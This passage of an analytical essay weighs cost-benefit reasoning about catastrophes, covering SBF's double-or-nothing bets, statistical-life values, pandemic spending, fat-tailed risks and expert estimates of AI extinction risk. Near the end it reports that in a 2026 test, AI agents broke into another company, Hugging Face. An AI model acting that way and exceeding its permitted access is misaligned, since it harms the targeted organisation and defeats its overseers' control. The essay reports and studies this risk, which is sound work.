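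Gigerenzer also cites the economists' theory of the second-best, which holds that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others won't necessarily bring us closer to it. Suppose a donor can save 100 people for certain or back a plan that really has a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000, which is 10 people in expectation. She thinks the chance is 5 percent, and she values lives by the square root of their number.

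| How she values lives | Saving 100 for certain | The plan, as she sees it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the number | 10 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Save the 100 |
| In proportion to the number | 100 | 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 | Back the plan |

Her two errors cancel out, so correcting only her insensitivity to numbers leads her to the worse choice. People who learn to multiply before they learn to doubt their estimates risk this mistake. But the theorem doesn't imply that partial corrections usually make things worse, and here it is better to correct the 5 percent too. Gigerenzer himself says that he aims to describe moral behaviour and help people reach their own goals, not to say how they ought to behave.

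*In Favor of Clear Thinking* (Bazerman and Greene, 2010) replies that Bennis and his colleagues are attacking a straw man, since a good analysis can include fairness, precedents and unintended effects. Bazerman and Greene see no evidence that following moral rules generally works better than a careful analysis. They argue that refusing to put a price on life does not avoid the question, because every safety budget sets a price anyway. In one experiment they describe, a drug company could raise the price of a cancer pill from $3 to $9, or sell the drug to a firm that it knew would charge $15. People who saw only one option judged the direct increase worse. People who compared the two judged the sale worse, which fits the patients' interests better.

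Bennis and his colleagues replied in *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes* that Bazerman and Greene had no evidence for their side either. They argued that an incomplete analysis is fine if what it leaves out is random, just as a sample can represent a population, but that people's estimates of costs and benefits are often biased. They added that an analyst who can count fairness or precedent as a consequence after the event can explain any choice. This is a good objection to cost-benefit analysis as a theory of how people behave, but a weaker one against someone who lists what she cares about before calculating. Bennis and his colleagues also conceded that neither calculation nor moral rules are enough on their own.

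Baron's reply is more specific. In several studies, researchers asked people which option they would choose and which would have the best consequences, all things considered. Some chose an option that they admitted would not have the best consequences. They can't be relying on hidden costs that the experimenter overlooked, or on a rule that they expect to work out better in the long run. They can't blame the difficulty of the calculation either, because they only had to see which of two numbers was larger. Baron asks why anyone should follow rules that harm people more than necessary. People who think that rights matter in themselves have an answer, but they have to defend it with a moral argument rather than with evidence that calculation often goes wrong.

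### Double or nothing

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruist causes. Cowen described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the new Earths added value and were not places people would have settled anyway. Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

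Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and the chance that anything survives by 0.51.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Size if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 × 10^-30 | about 10^30 | 7.2 |

After ten rounds, the player has gained 22 percent in expectation and has almost certainly destroyed the world. There is always a reason to play one more round, but a player who never stops is certain to end up with nothing. The devil's offers to the dying person had the same structure but far better terms than this game, in which each round carries a 49 percent risk for a 2 percent expected gain. As with the rescue team's choice, someone can value every life equally and still refuse to play.

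Bankman-Fried had said something similar about money. Gamblers who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over many bets use the Kelly criterion. For a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 percent chance of winning, it tells them to stake 2 percent of their money each time. In December 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he would bet far more than this, because an extra dollar was worth almost as much to him however many he already had. A small donor can reasonably say this, since her gifts barely change how much a cause still needs. It was much less true of him, because his fortune was a large share of all the money promised to the causes he favoured.

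Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw deposits it no longer had. About $8 billion had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research, and elsewhere. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. At the trial Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he had said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. She also said he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarianism.

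The court established Bankman-Fried's fraud, and he had spoken publicly about his taste for enormous bets, but nobody has established that the philosophy caused the fraud. The jury had to decide whether he intended to defraud people, not why. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to help them, although what she said fits his public statements. Bankman-Fried denied intending to steal. After the collapse he also told the journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, which, if true, makes a sincere calculation less likely. Many people with no interest in moral philosophy have also used customers' money to cover their losses.

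If he did reason this way, Yudkowsky's rule was meant for cases like this fraud, because the person doing the calculation would also gain money and power from the result. The fraud differs from Cowen's game because the deposits belonged to customers who had not agreed to the bet. A rule against taking other people's money is enough to rule out gambling with those deposits, whatever one's view about small probabilities.

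Two months before FTX failed, Karnofsky published a warning about maximising in general. He argued that anybody who maximises one thing will by default sacrifice everything else, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they don't agree on what it is and can't measure it reliably. He thought the movement had mostly avoided trouble because its members had good judgment and disliked extremes, not because its ideas protected them, and he worried that this might not last as it grew. He recommended moderation and giving some weight to several moral views.

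His warning applies much less to a donor choosing between two malaria charities, because she can give to the one that saves more lives without deceiving anyone or risking money that isn't hers.

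## Cost-benefit analysis of large and neglected dangers

Governments weigh lives against money whenever they regulate cars, workplaces or air pollution. Since the Reagan administration, American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of their major regulations. Officials can use the same method for a disaster that may not happen in their lifetimes, where feelings are little guide because most years have no victims.

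### The value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis needs a figure for the value of saving a life, and agencies derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to reduce the expected number of deaths by one, and that total is the value of a statistical life. It does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

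The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, sets the health department's central figure at $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. He raises the central figure by about 1.1 percent a year above inflation, assuming that people pay more for safety as their earnings grow.

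Once an agency has set a value for one life, it multiplies that value by the number of lives saved. But the value itself comes from individuals, who may be insensitive to the size of a risk. If an agency divided the offers in the survey about chlorinated drinking water by the risks, it would value a life about 150 times less for the large risk than for the small one. American agencies instead rely mainly on the extra pay that people get for dangerous jobs. Choosing a job involves real money, but workers may not know how large the risks are.

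### A pandemic, step by step

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, give most of the inputs needed to analyse a pandemic about as bad as COVID-19. They estimate that such pandemics occur about once a century, and put the confirmed American death toll from COVID-19 at over 1.2 million. They think a package of measures could plausibly cut the risk by a fifth. The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, and an observatory to monitor wastewater for new germs. The costs they list come to about $300 billion over ten years.

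| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | One pandemic per century | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 1% × 1.2 million | 12,000 a year |
| Reduction bought | A fifth of the risk | 2,400 fewer deaths a year |
| Value | 2,400 × $14.2 million | $34 billion a year |
| Cost | $300 billion over ten years | $30 billion a year |

The benefit slightly exceeds the cost. The package costs about $91 a year for each of 330 million Americans and reduces each person's risk of death by about 7 in a million, which is worth $103 at the official figure. The costs are a few years old, and adjusting them for inflation would remove most of the difference. The package breaks even if it reduces the annual risk from 1 percent to about 0.82 percent.

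The table leaves out discounting, which makes a benefit count for less the later it arrives. This changes nothing if each year's spending protects people in that same year. But if the money takes ten years to have its effect, as it might with vaccine research, a discount rate of 3 percent a year shrinks the $34 billion benefit to 34 / 1.03^10, or about $25 billion. A rate of 7 percent shrinks it to $17 billion, and the package then fails, although it saves just as many lives.

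The discount rate is partly a political choice. The Biden administration lowered it to 2 percent in its 2023 guidance to agencies, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Robinson, who studies regulation at Harvard, notes that the Trump administration rescinded that guidance in January 2025. The health department's 2026 values use 3 and 7 percent.

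Analysts must also choose whether to count lives or years of life. COVID-19 mostly killed older people. Kearsley values a year of life at $611,000 when the discount rate is 3 percent. If the average victim would otherwise have lived ten more years, the benefit falls from $34 billion to about $15 billion, which is half the cost. Someone who thinks all lives count equally still has to decide whether an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old have equal amounts to lose.

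However, the table counts only deaths. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, including lost output and lasting illness as well as an expected 625,000 deaths. Counting those other losses would make the package look considerably better.

A person could not have reached any of these conclusions just by feeling concerned about pandemics. The arithmetic shows which assumptions the answer depends on and how much each would have to change to reverse it, though it doesn't settle the question.

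### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Many longtermists, as people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future are called, argue for preventing catastrophes by counting the huge number of people who might otherwise never live. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now for minute reductions in the risk of extinction. Voters would not accept such a policy, so a democratic government can't adopt it. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do.

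They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their probabilities mainly from Toby Ord. He puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. (The first two figures are for catastrophes that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, so they leave out some events that would kill billions.) The argument then runs:

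1. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17 percent a century. Spread evenly, that is 1.85 percent a decade.
2. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive, so each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is at least 5/9 of that. After allowing for people who die of other causes first, it is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
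3. Measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade would cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. That reduces each American's risk by about 0.055 points and saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
5. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years leaves $646 billion.

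The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The rows with $14.2 million apply the current official figure to their method.

| Cut in the decade's risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.1 points, counting only Americans now alive | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | $1.30 |
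| 0.1 points | $14.2 million | 3% | $1.9 trillion | $4.80 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
| 0.01 points | $14.2 million | 3% | $190 billion | $0.50 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1. They also leave out the lives of foreigners and deaths in smaller catastrophes. On the cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but several countries could sensibly share the cost.

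This argument avoids most of the problems with estimates of the value of the distant future. It does not depend on how many people will ever live, so Thorstad's corrections to estimates of the future population don't affect it. Its probabilities are far too large to raise the worry about fanaticism. It also doesn't depend on whether creating happy people is good.

The weakest input is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 worlds like ours. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but nobody has measured the reduction. On Ord's estimates, the measures would have to remove about a twentieth of the total risk. If those estimates are ten times too high and the measures still remove a twentieth, the risk falls by only 0.01 percentage points, and the package fails the cost-benefit test even with the more generous value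 of a life and discount rate. The calculation is therefore more sensitive to errors in the forecasts, which rely most heavily on judgment, than to changes in the value of a life.

Shulman and Thornley's partial reply is that the pandemic measures, which account for most of the cost, pass the test on the observed frequency of COVID-scale outbreaks alone. The margin in that calculation was thin, and a frequency based on one or two events in a century is uncertain. Still, it is much better evidence than a forecast of something that has never happened.

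A package can also pass a cost-benefit test when some of its parts would fail. The listed nuclear and AI measures account for perhaps $20 billion of the total cost, so if they were very effective, the package could pass even if the observatory was not worth building. One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. In the paper's illustration, an engineered germ has a 10 percent chance of escaping and a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation if it does, a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and the observatory would halve the second. Either alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever was added second would remove only a quarter of a point. Officials should therefore test each measure given the others they have already funded.

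Some people object that the method gives the future too little weight. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that life would become much better than it is today. Voters may care more about the future than the analysis assumes.

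Shulman and Thornley would include citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay" in cost-benefit analysis, meaning the amount they would contribute to uphold their moral commitments. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild civilisation. This has some precedent, since the Department of Justice once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

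However, an agency could probably find out what people would pay for refuges only by asking them, which is contingent valuation again. A household might well offer the same $5 whether the refuges would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth or by a thousandth. The government could use that figure to judge how much spending citizens will tolerate, but hardly to judge what the refuges are worth.

### When the worst cases dominate

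The analysis of the pandemic used one size of disaster. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some dangers the answer depends almost entirely on the extreme cases, and that the expected loss may have no limit. In Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the example is global warming. From 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, he derived a chance of about 5 percent that temperatures would eventually rise by more than 10°C, and about 1 percent that they would rise by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". (Climate scientists have since narrowed the range. In 2021 the UN's climate panel judged a warming of between 2 and 5°C very likely if carbon dioxide doubles.)

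Weitzman's general point does not depend on those numbers. We learn how likely extreme events are from experience, which includes few or none of them. Once we allow for this ignorance, the probability distribution has a heavy, or "fat", tail. The result is his dismal theorem, that if people are also averse to risk in a standard way, the expected loss is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis then has no finite total to compare with the cost of reducing the danger.

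Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Let c be the amount people have to consume, and suppose that the harm of falling to a low c grows like c^(1−α), where a higher α means more aversion to risk. Let the probability density near zero follow c^k, where a lower k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if

k + 2 − α > 0

The table shows what happens in his two examples each time consumption falls by a further factor of ten.

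| | α = 2.5, k = 1.5 | α = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of falling that far shrinks by a factor of | 316 | 100 |
| The harm grows by a factor of | 32 | 316 |
| The expected loss added, compared with the step before | a tenth as much | 3.2 times as much |

With the first pair of values, each worse case adds less than the one before, so the total approaches a finite value. With the second, each worse case adds more, so the total grows without limit. A fat tail has this effect only if it is very fat or the aversion to risk is very strong.

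Nordhaus objects that the theorem also requires the harm to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, we should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, which applies the ceiling on value to losses. He also looked at past climates and economic collapses and found no tail fat enough for the theorem to apply.

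He further points out that the theorem does not include policies. If the expected loss is infinite under every policy, it cannot help us choose between them. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect what we spend on stopping smaller ones, however much they add to the expected loss.

Weitzman avoids an infinite total by adding something like the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people would give up consumption to lower the risk of losing civilisation. The answer then depends heavily on that number and on how far into the tail the analyst looks. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal argument. Those ideas survive Nordhaus's objections fairly well, because Nordhaus agrees that extreme cases can matter a great deal even when the total is finite.

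The pandemic calculation illustrates this. Suppose outbreaks ten times as deadly as COVID-19 are ten times rarer, and outbreaks a hundred times as deadly are a hundred times rarer. Each size then adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, for a total of 36,000. If the measures cut all three risks by a fifth, their benefit triples to about $102 billion a year, and the package passes even with a ten-year delay and a 7 percent discount rate. If each larger size is instead a hundred times rarer than the last, the total is only about 13,300, and the single-size calculation was nearly right. With one or two such outbreaks a century to learn from, we can't be sure which assumption is closer to the truth.

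### Does calculation beat judgment?

In a meta-analysis published in 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined studies that compared professionals' judgments with statistical formulas on the same predictions about health and behaviour, such as a patient's diagnosis. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, while the professionals did so in only 6 to 16 percent. The formulas were still more accurate when the professionals were experienced.

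A formula of this kind applies the same weights to every case, whereas a clinician may weigh a symptom heavily one day and ignore it the next. The results therefore favour combining information by rule. This gives some support to cost-benefit analysis, since an official who multiplies probability by deaths treats every danger alike. But researchers fit the formulas to many past cases with known outcomes and check them against new ones. Nobody has a set of past global catastrophes to use in this way, so the official's estimates of probability and deaths come from the same kind of judgment that the formulas outperformed. Shulman and Thornley concede that AI researchers' forecasts in one survey changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently.

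The evidence therefore applies well to road deaths, reasonably well to floods and earthquakes, and poorly to events that have never happened. For the last group, the case for calculating is that it makes the guesses explicit, so other people can dispute them one at a time.

People may not use the results of a cost-benefit analysis. Lucius Caviola, Nadira Faulmüller and colleagues reported in 2014 that donors who saw one charity gave more if it spent little on administration, and largely ignored how many lives it saved per dollar. Donors who compared two charities gave according to cost-effectiveness. Dickert and colleagues read this as evidence that people use cost-effectiveness, but only when it is easy to evaluate.

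Officials could apply the lesson by comparing programmes side by side. The pandemic measures cost about $12.5 million per death averted. The EPA said in 2024 that tighter limits on fine particles in the air would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and yield up to $46 billion in net benefits, or as much as $77 for each dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $0.6 billion, or some $130,000 per death averted. Even if the true cost is several times higher, the air rule would prevent deaths at a far lower cost than the pandemic measures if we count only COVID-scale outbreaks.

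### Benefits that nobody counts

The fine-particle rule also shows how much the result depends on what an agency includes. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered its past estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency still counts what the rules cost companies. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method for valuing health risks, told reporters that this amounts to valuing the lives saved at zero (Carrier Management, 2026).

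Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency has estimated the uncertainty in these benefits for decades, with the support of outside scientific reviewers. They add that the costs are uncertain too, and that the new analysis spent only six lines on that uncertainty. They are right that uncertainty is no reason to use zero. If a rule might save between 1,000 and 5,000 people, zero is outside the range of the evidence.

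Some critics think this kind of omission is built into the method. In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue that a company can usually say what a new filter costs, while nobody can price a lost species or a childhood spent with asthma. The analysis then favours doing little while appearing precise. Agencies can also err in the other direction. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its own 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to support regulations the agency wanted.

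Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, defends cost-benefit analysis mainly as a correction for the way people think. Public concern follows vivid recent events, and people neglect both the probability of a frightening outcome and the number of its victims. Cost-benefit analysis makes officials look at effects that nobody is protesting about. Sunstein thinks an agency may go ahead with a regulation when benefits it can't quantify justify the cost, and he does not claim that everything has a price.

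For those benefits he recommends a break-even calculation of how large the missing benefit would have to be to change the decision. If the pandemic measures take ten years to work and we discount at 3 percent, the deaths they avert are worth about $4.6 billion a year less than the measures cost. The measures are still worth adopting if a pandemic's other damage, such as lost output, missed schooling and lasting illness, comes to at least $3.1 trillion. An official can judge whether the damage would be that large without estimating it exactly, and given Cutler and Summers's total of $16 trillion, it probably would be.

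This answers the objection about measurement well, but it does not help with objections that don't concern amounts, such as the claim that a government may not deliberately harm some people to benefit others. It also works only if somebody starts an analysis. American agencies have to analyse the major rules they propose, but not dangers that nobody proposes to address.

A similar problem arises with famines and genocides, where public concern may fade as the number of victims grows. According to Dickert and colleagues, Paul Slovic and his colleagues suggest that organisations decide in advance how many lives at risk will automatically trigger action. Officials set this number when they are calm, and no longer have to wait until they feel moved. Dickert and colleagues also suggest requiring officials to justify inaction as well as action.

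A fixed threshold is insensitive to scope both below and above the cutoff. If the threshold is 100,000 people at risk, 99,000 get no automatic response and 5 million get the same one as 100,000. The threshold also doesn't depend on whether action would help or what it would cost, and it gives a reluctant government a reason to dispute the count. These faults matter less if reaching the threshold triggers an analysis instead of a particular response.

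Such a rule could cover rare disasters if officials based its threshold on expected deaths. An agency that had to analyse every danger expected to kill more than 1,000 Americans a year would have to analyse COVID-scale pandemics even in years without an outbreak, because their expected toll is 12,000 deaths a year. A threshold based on probability would exclude rare disasters. Nordhaus describes a building code that plans only for earthquakes with at least a 1 percent annual chance of happening. Under that code, a city with a 0.5 percent annual chance of an earthquake that would kill 400,000 people could ignore an expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year.

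## The calculation applied to AI catastrophe

A rule requiring agencies to analyse every danger with an expected toll of more than 1,000 American deaths a year would cover anything with more than a 1-in-330,000 annual chance of killing everyone. Many AI researchers think the risk from advanced AI is far higher than that. An analysis would also have to estimate how much a given sum of money would lower the risk, and its conclusion would depend mostly on that estimate.

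### Counting only people alive now

Suppose a $10 billion programme lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. The table counts the roughly 8 billion people alive today and leaves out everyone who might be born later.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $12.5 million |

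At $1,250 a life, the programme would compete with the best global health charities. At $12.5 million a life, its cost is just under the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation puts on a statistical life, but only if the government counts foreigners equally. If it counts only Americans, the cost is about $300 million a life, far above the department's figure.

The reduction in the chance of catastrophe equals the total risk multiplied by the share of that risk the spending removes. A reduction of one in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, means removing a hundredth of a 10 percent risk or a tenth of a 1 percent risk. People argue a lot about the total risk, but hardly anyone has estimated the share that spending would remove.

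### What the published estimates measure

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for that wording, which 1,321 people answered. AI Impacts ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. About 10 percent of nearly 20,000 invited researchers responded, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

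The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and tournaments, asks about a different event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates and introduces a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Harford (2026) quotes the dashboard's figures in *The problem with P(doom)*.

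| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | Mean 18.3%; about a quarter gave 25% or more |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 | 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
| AI models | September 2026 | AI kills roughly a billion people | Under 0.5% by 2030, under 5% by 2050 | |
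| *History:* AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| *History:* AI experts | Late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| *History:* superforecasters | Late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter gave 1% or more |

(Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars.)

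The calculation depends on which outcome is at stake. Permanent disempowerment might leave everyone alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, and that a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some other way to kill the survivors. Suppose $10 billion removes a hundredth of the risk. If the risk is a 10 percent chance that all 8 billion people die, the cost per expected life saved is $1,250. If it is a 2 percent chance that 800 million people die, the cost is $62,500.

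Looser definitions of catastrophe produce higher estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe. Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was about 50 percent.

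Individual researchers have given higher figures than the surveys. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent with no time limit. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate it.

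An estimate of 10 percent comes up often, but the sources may be repeating each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the median answer of 241 language models was also 10 percent, and warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts. Their agreement therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the polls. The models behind the institute's dashboard may also be repeating published estimates, because they search the web before they answer.

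### Is AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say some people count extinction as an unfathomably large loss because it would prevent all future lives, which would make preventing it everyone's top priority however unlikely it was. The same fanatical reasoning leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

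The usual reply is that the stated probabilities aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about one in 260, and few people think a government should ignore a one-in-260 chance of losing its whole population. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, writing that even a 1 percent chance of billions of deaths would justify drastic measures. Their main complaint is that nobody has a sound method for arriving at the 1 percent, which they consider important because so much depends on the figure.

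However, a single donor can remove only a small part of the total risk. Suppose the $10 billion programme cuts the chance of extinction by one in 1,000, and someone pays $10,000 of the cost. If her gift has a proportional effect, it lowers the chance by one in a billion. A rule that ignores chances this small would dismiss her gift, but the rule fails here as it did with the doses of vaccine. It makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole, and at $1,250 a life it is an ordinary good investment.

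The charge is fairer if the programme cuts the chance of catastrophe by only one in 10 million. Counting only people alive now, it then costs $12.5 million per life saved, far more than mosquito nets do. A defender could also count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, which lowers the cost to $10 per life. But the case for the programme then does rest on a tiny probability of an enormous gain, and anyone who rejects fanaticism can reject it too.

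So the answer to the charge depends on the size of the reduction, which is hard to define as well as to measure. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with an asteroid. We can estimate the chance that an asteroid hits us if nobody tries to deflect it, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce that chance. AI has no obvious equivalent of nobody trying, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a useful product. An analyst could still compare a policy with what companies would do without it, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. But a survey that covers only the total risk does not provide that comparison.

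Another similarity to a mugging is that those who warn of AI catastrophe may profit from the warning. Tim Harford notes that forecasts are a way to attract attention, and that AI companies are certainly getting it. This is a good reason to discount what companies claim about their own products, but a weaker reason to discount the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented.

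### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI catastrophe. An insurer can point to past accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superhuman AI. An astronomer can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. Participants argued for months, with money on offer for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

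They also argue that we cannot tell from a track record whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show from the forecasters' scores that this one is worse.

That figure is too high for an ordinary tournament. It assumes that the two people forecast different events, so luck in which events they get outweighs the difference between them. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones, and a rough calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts instead. If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 forecasts are enough. A tournament could therefore, in principle, detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

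A good forecasting record on floods or coups still might not carry over to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to narrow this gap by asking about smaller harms from AI. The median expert in its 2026 survey gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such events happen much more or less often than forecasters expect, we will learn something about their forecasts of larger ones. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, gives this kind of accountability as a reason to state probabilities at all.

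Others object that doubt about the estimates doesn't make the risk small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Suppose an official thinks that 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be the right figure. Her overall probability is their average, about 3.7 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent estimate. Even if she gives that estimate a one-in-ten chance of being right and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the weighted average is still about 1.5 percent.

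But an official should not give weight to an estimate merely because somebody has stated it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. If we gave their announcement a one-in-ten chance of being right, we would be left with an 8 percent chance of aliens landing, which is absurd. As with the formula for model error, the result depends on how likely the event is if the argument for it fails.

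Evidence about how AI systems behave can help us estimate the probability of catastrophe. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test broke into another company, Hugging Face. Loss of control is therefore no longer only hypothetical, though the incident is far from showing that AI could kill everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a designed virus would probably fail because so many steps in making it have to go right. His argument supports a lower probability. People can check both kinds of evidence without agreeing on the probability itself.

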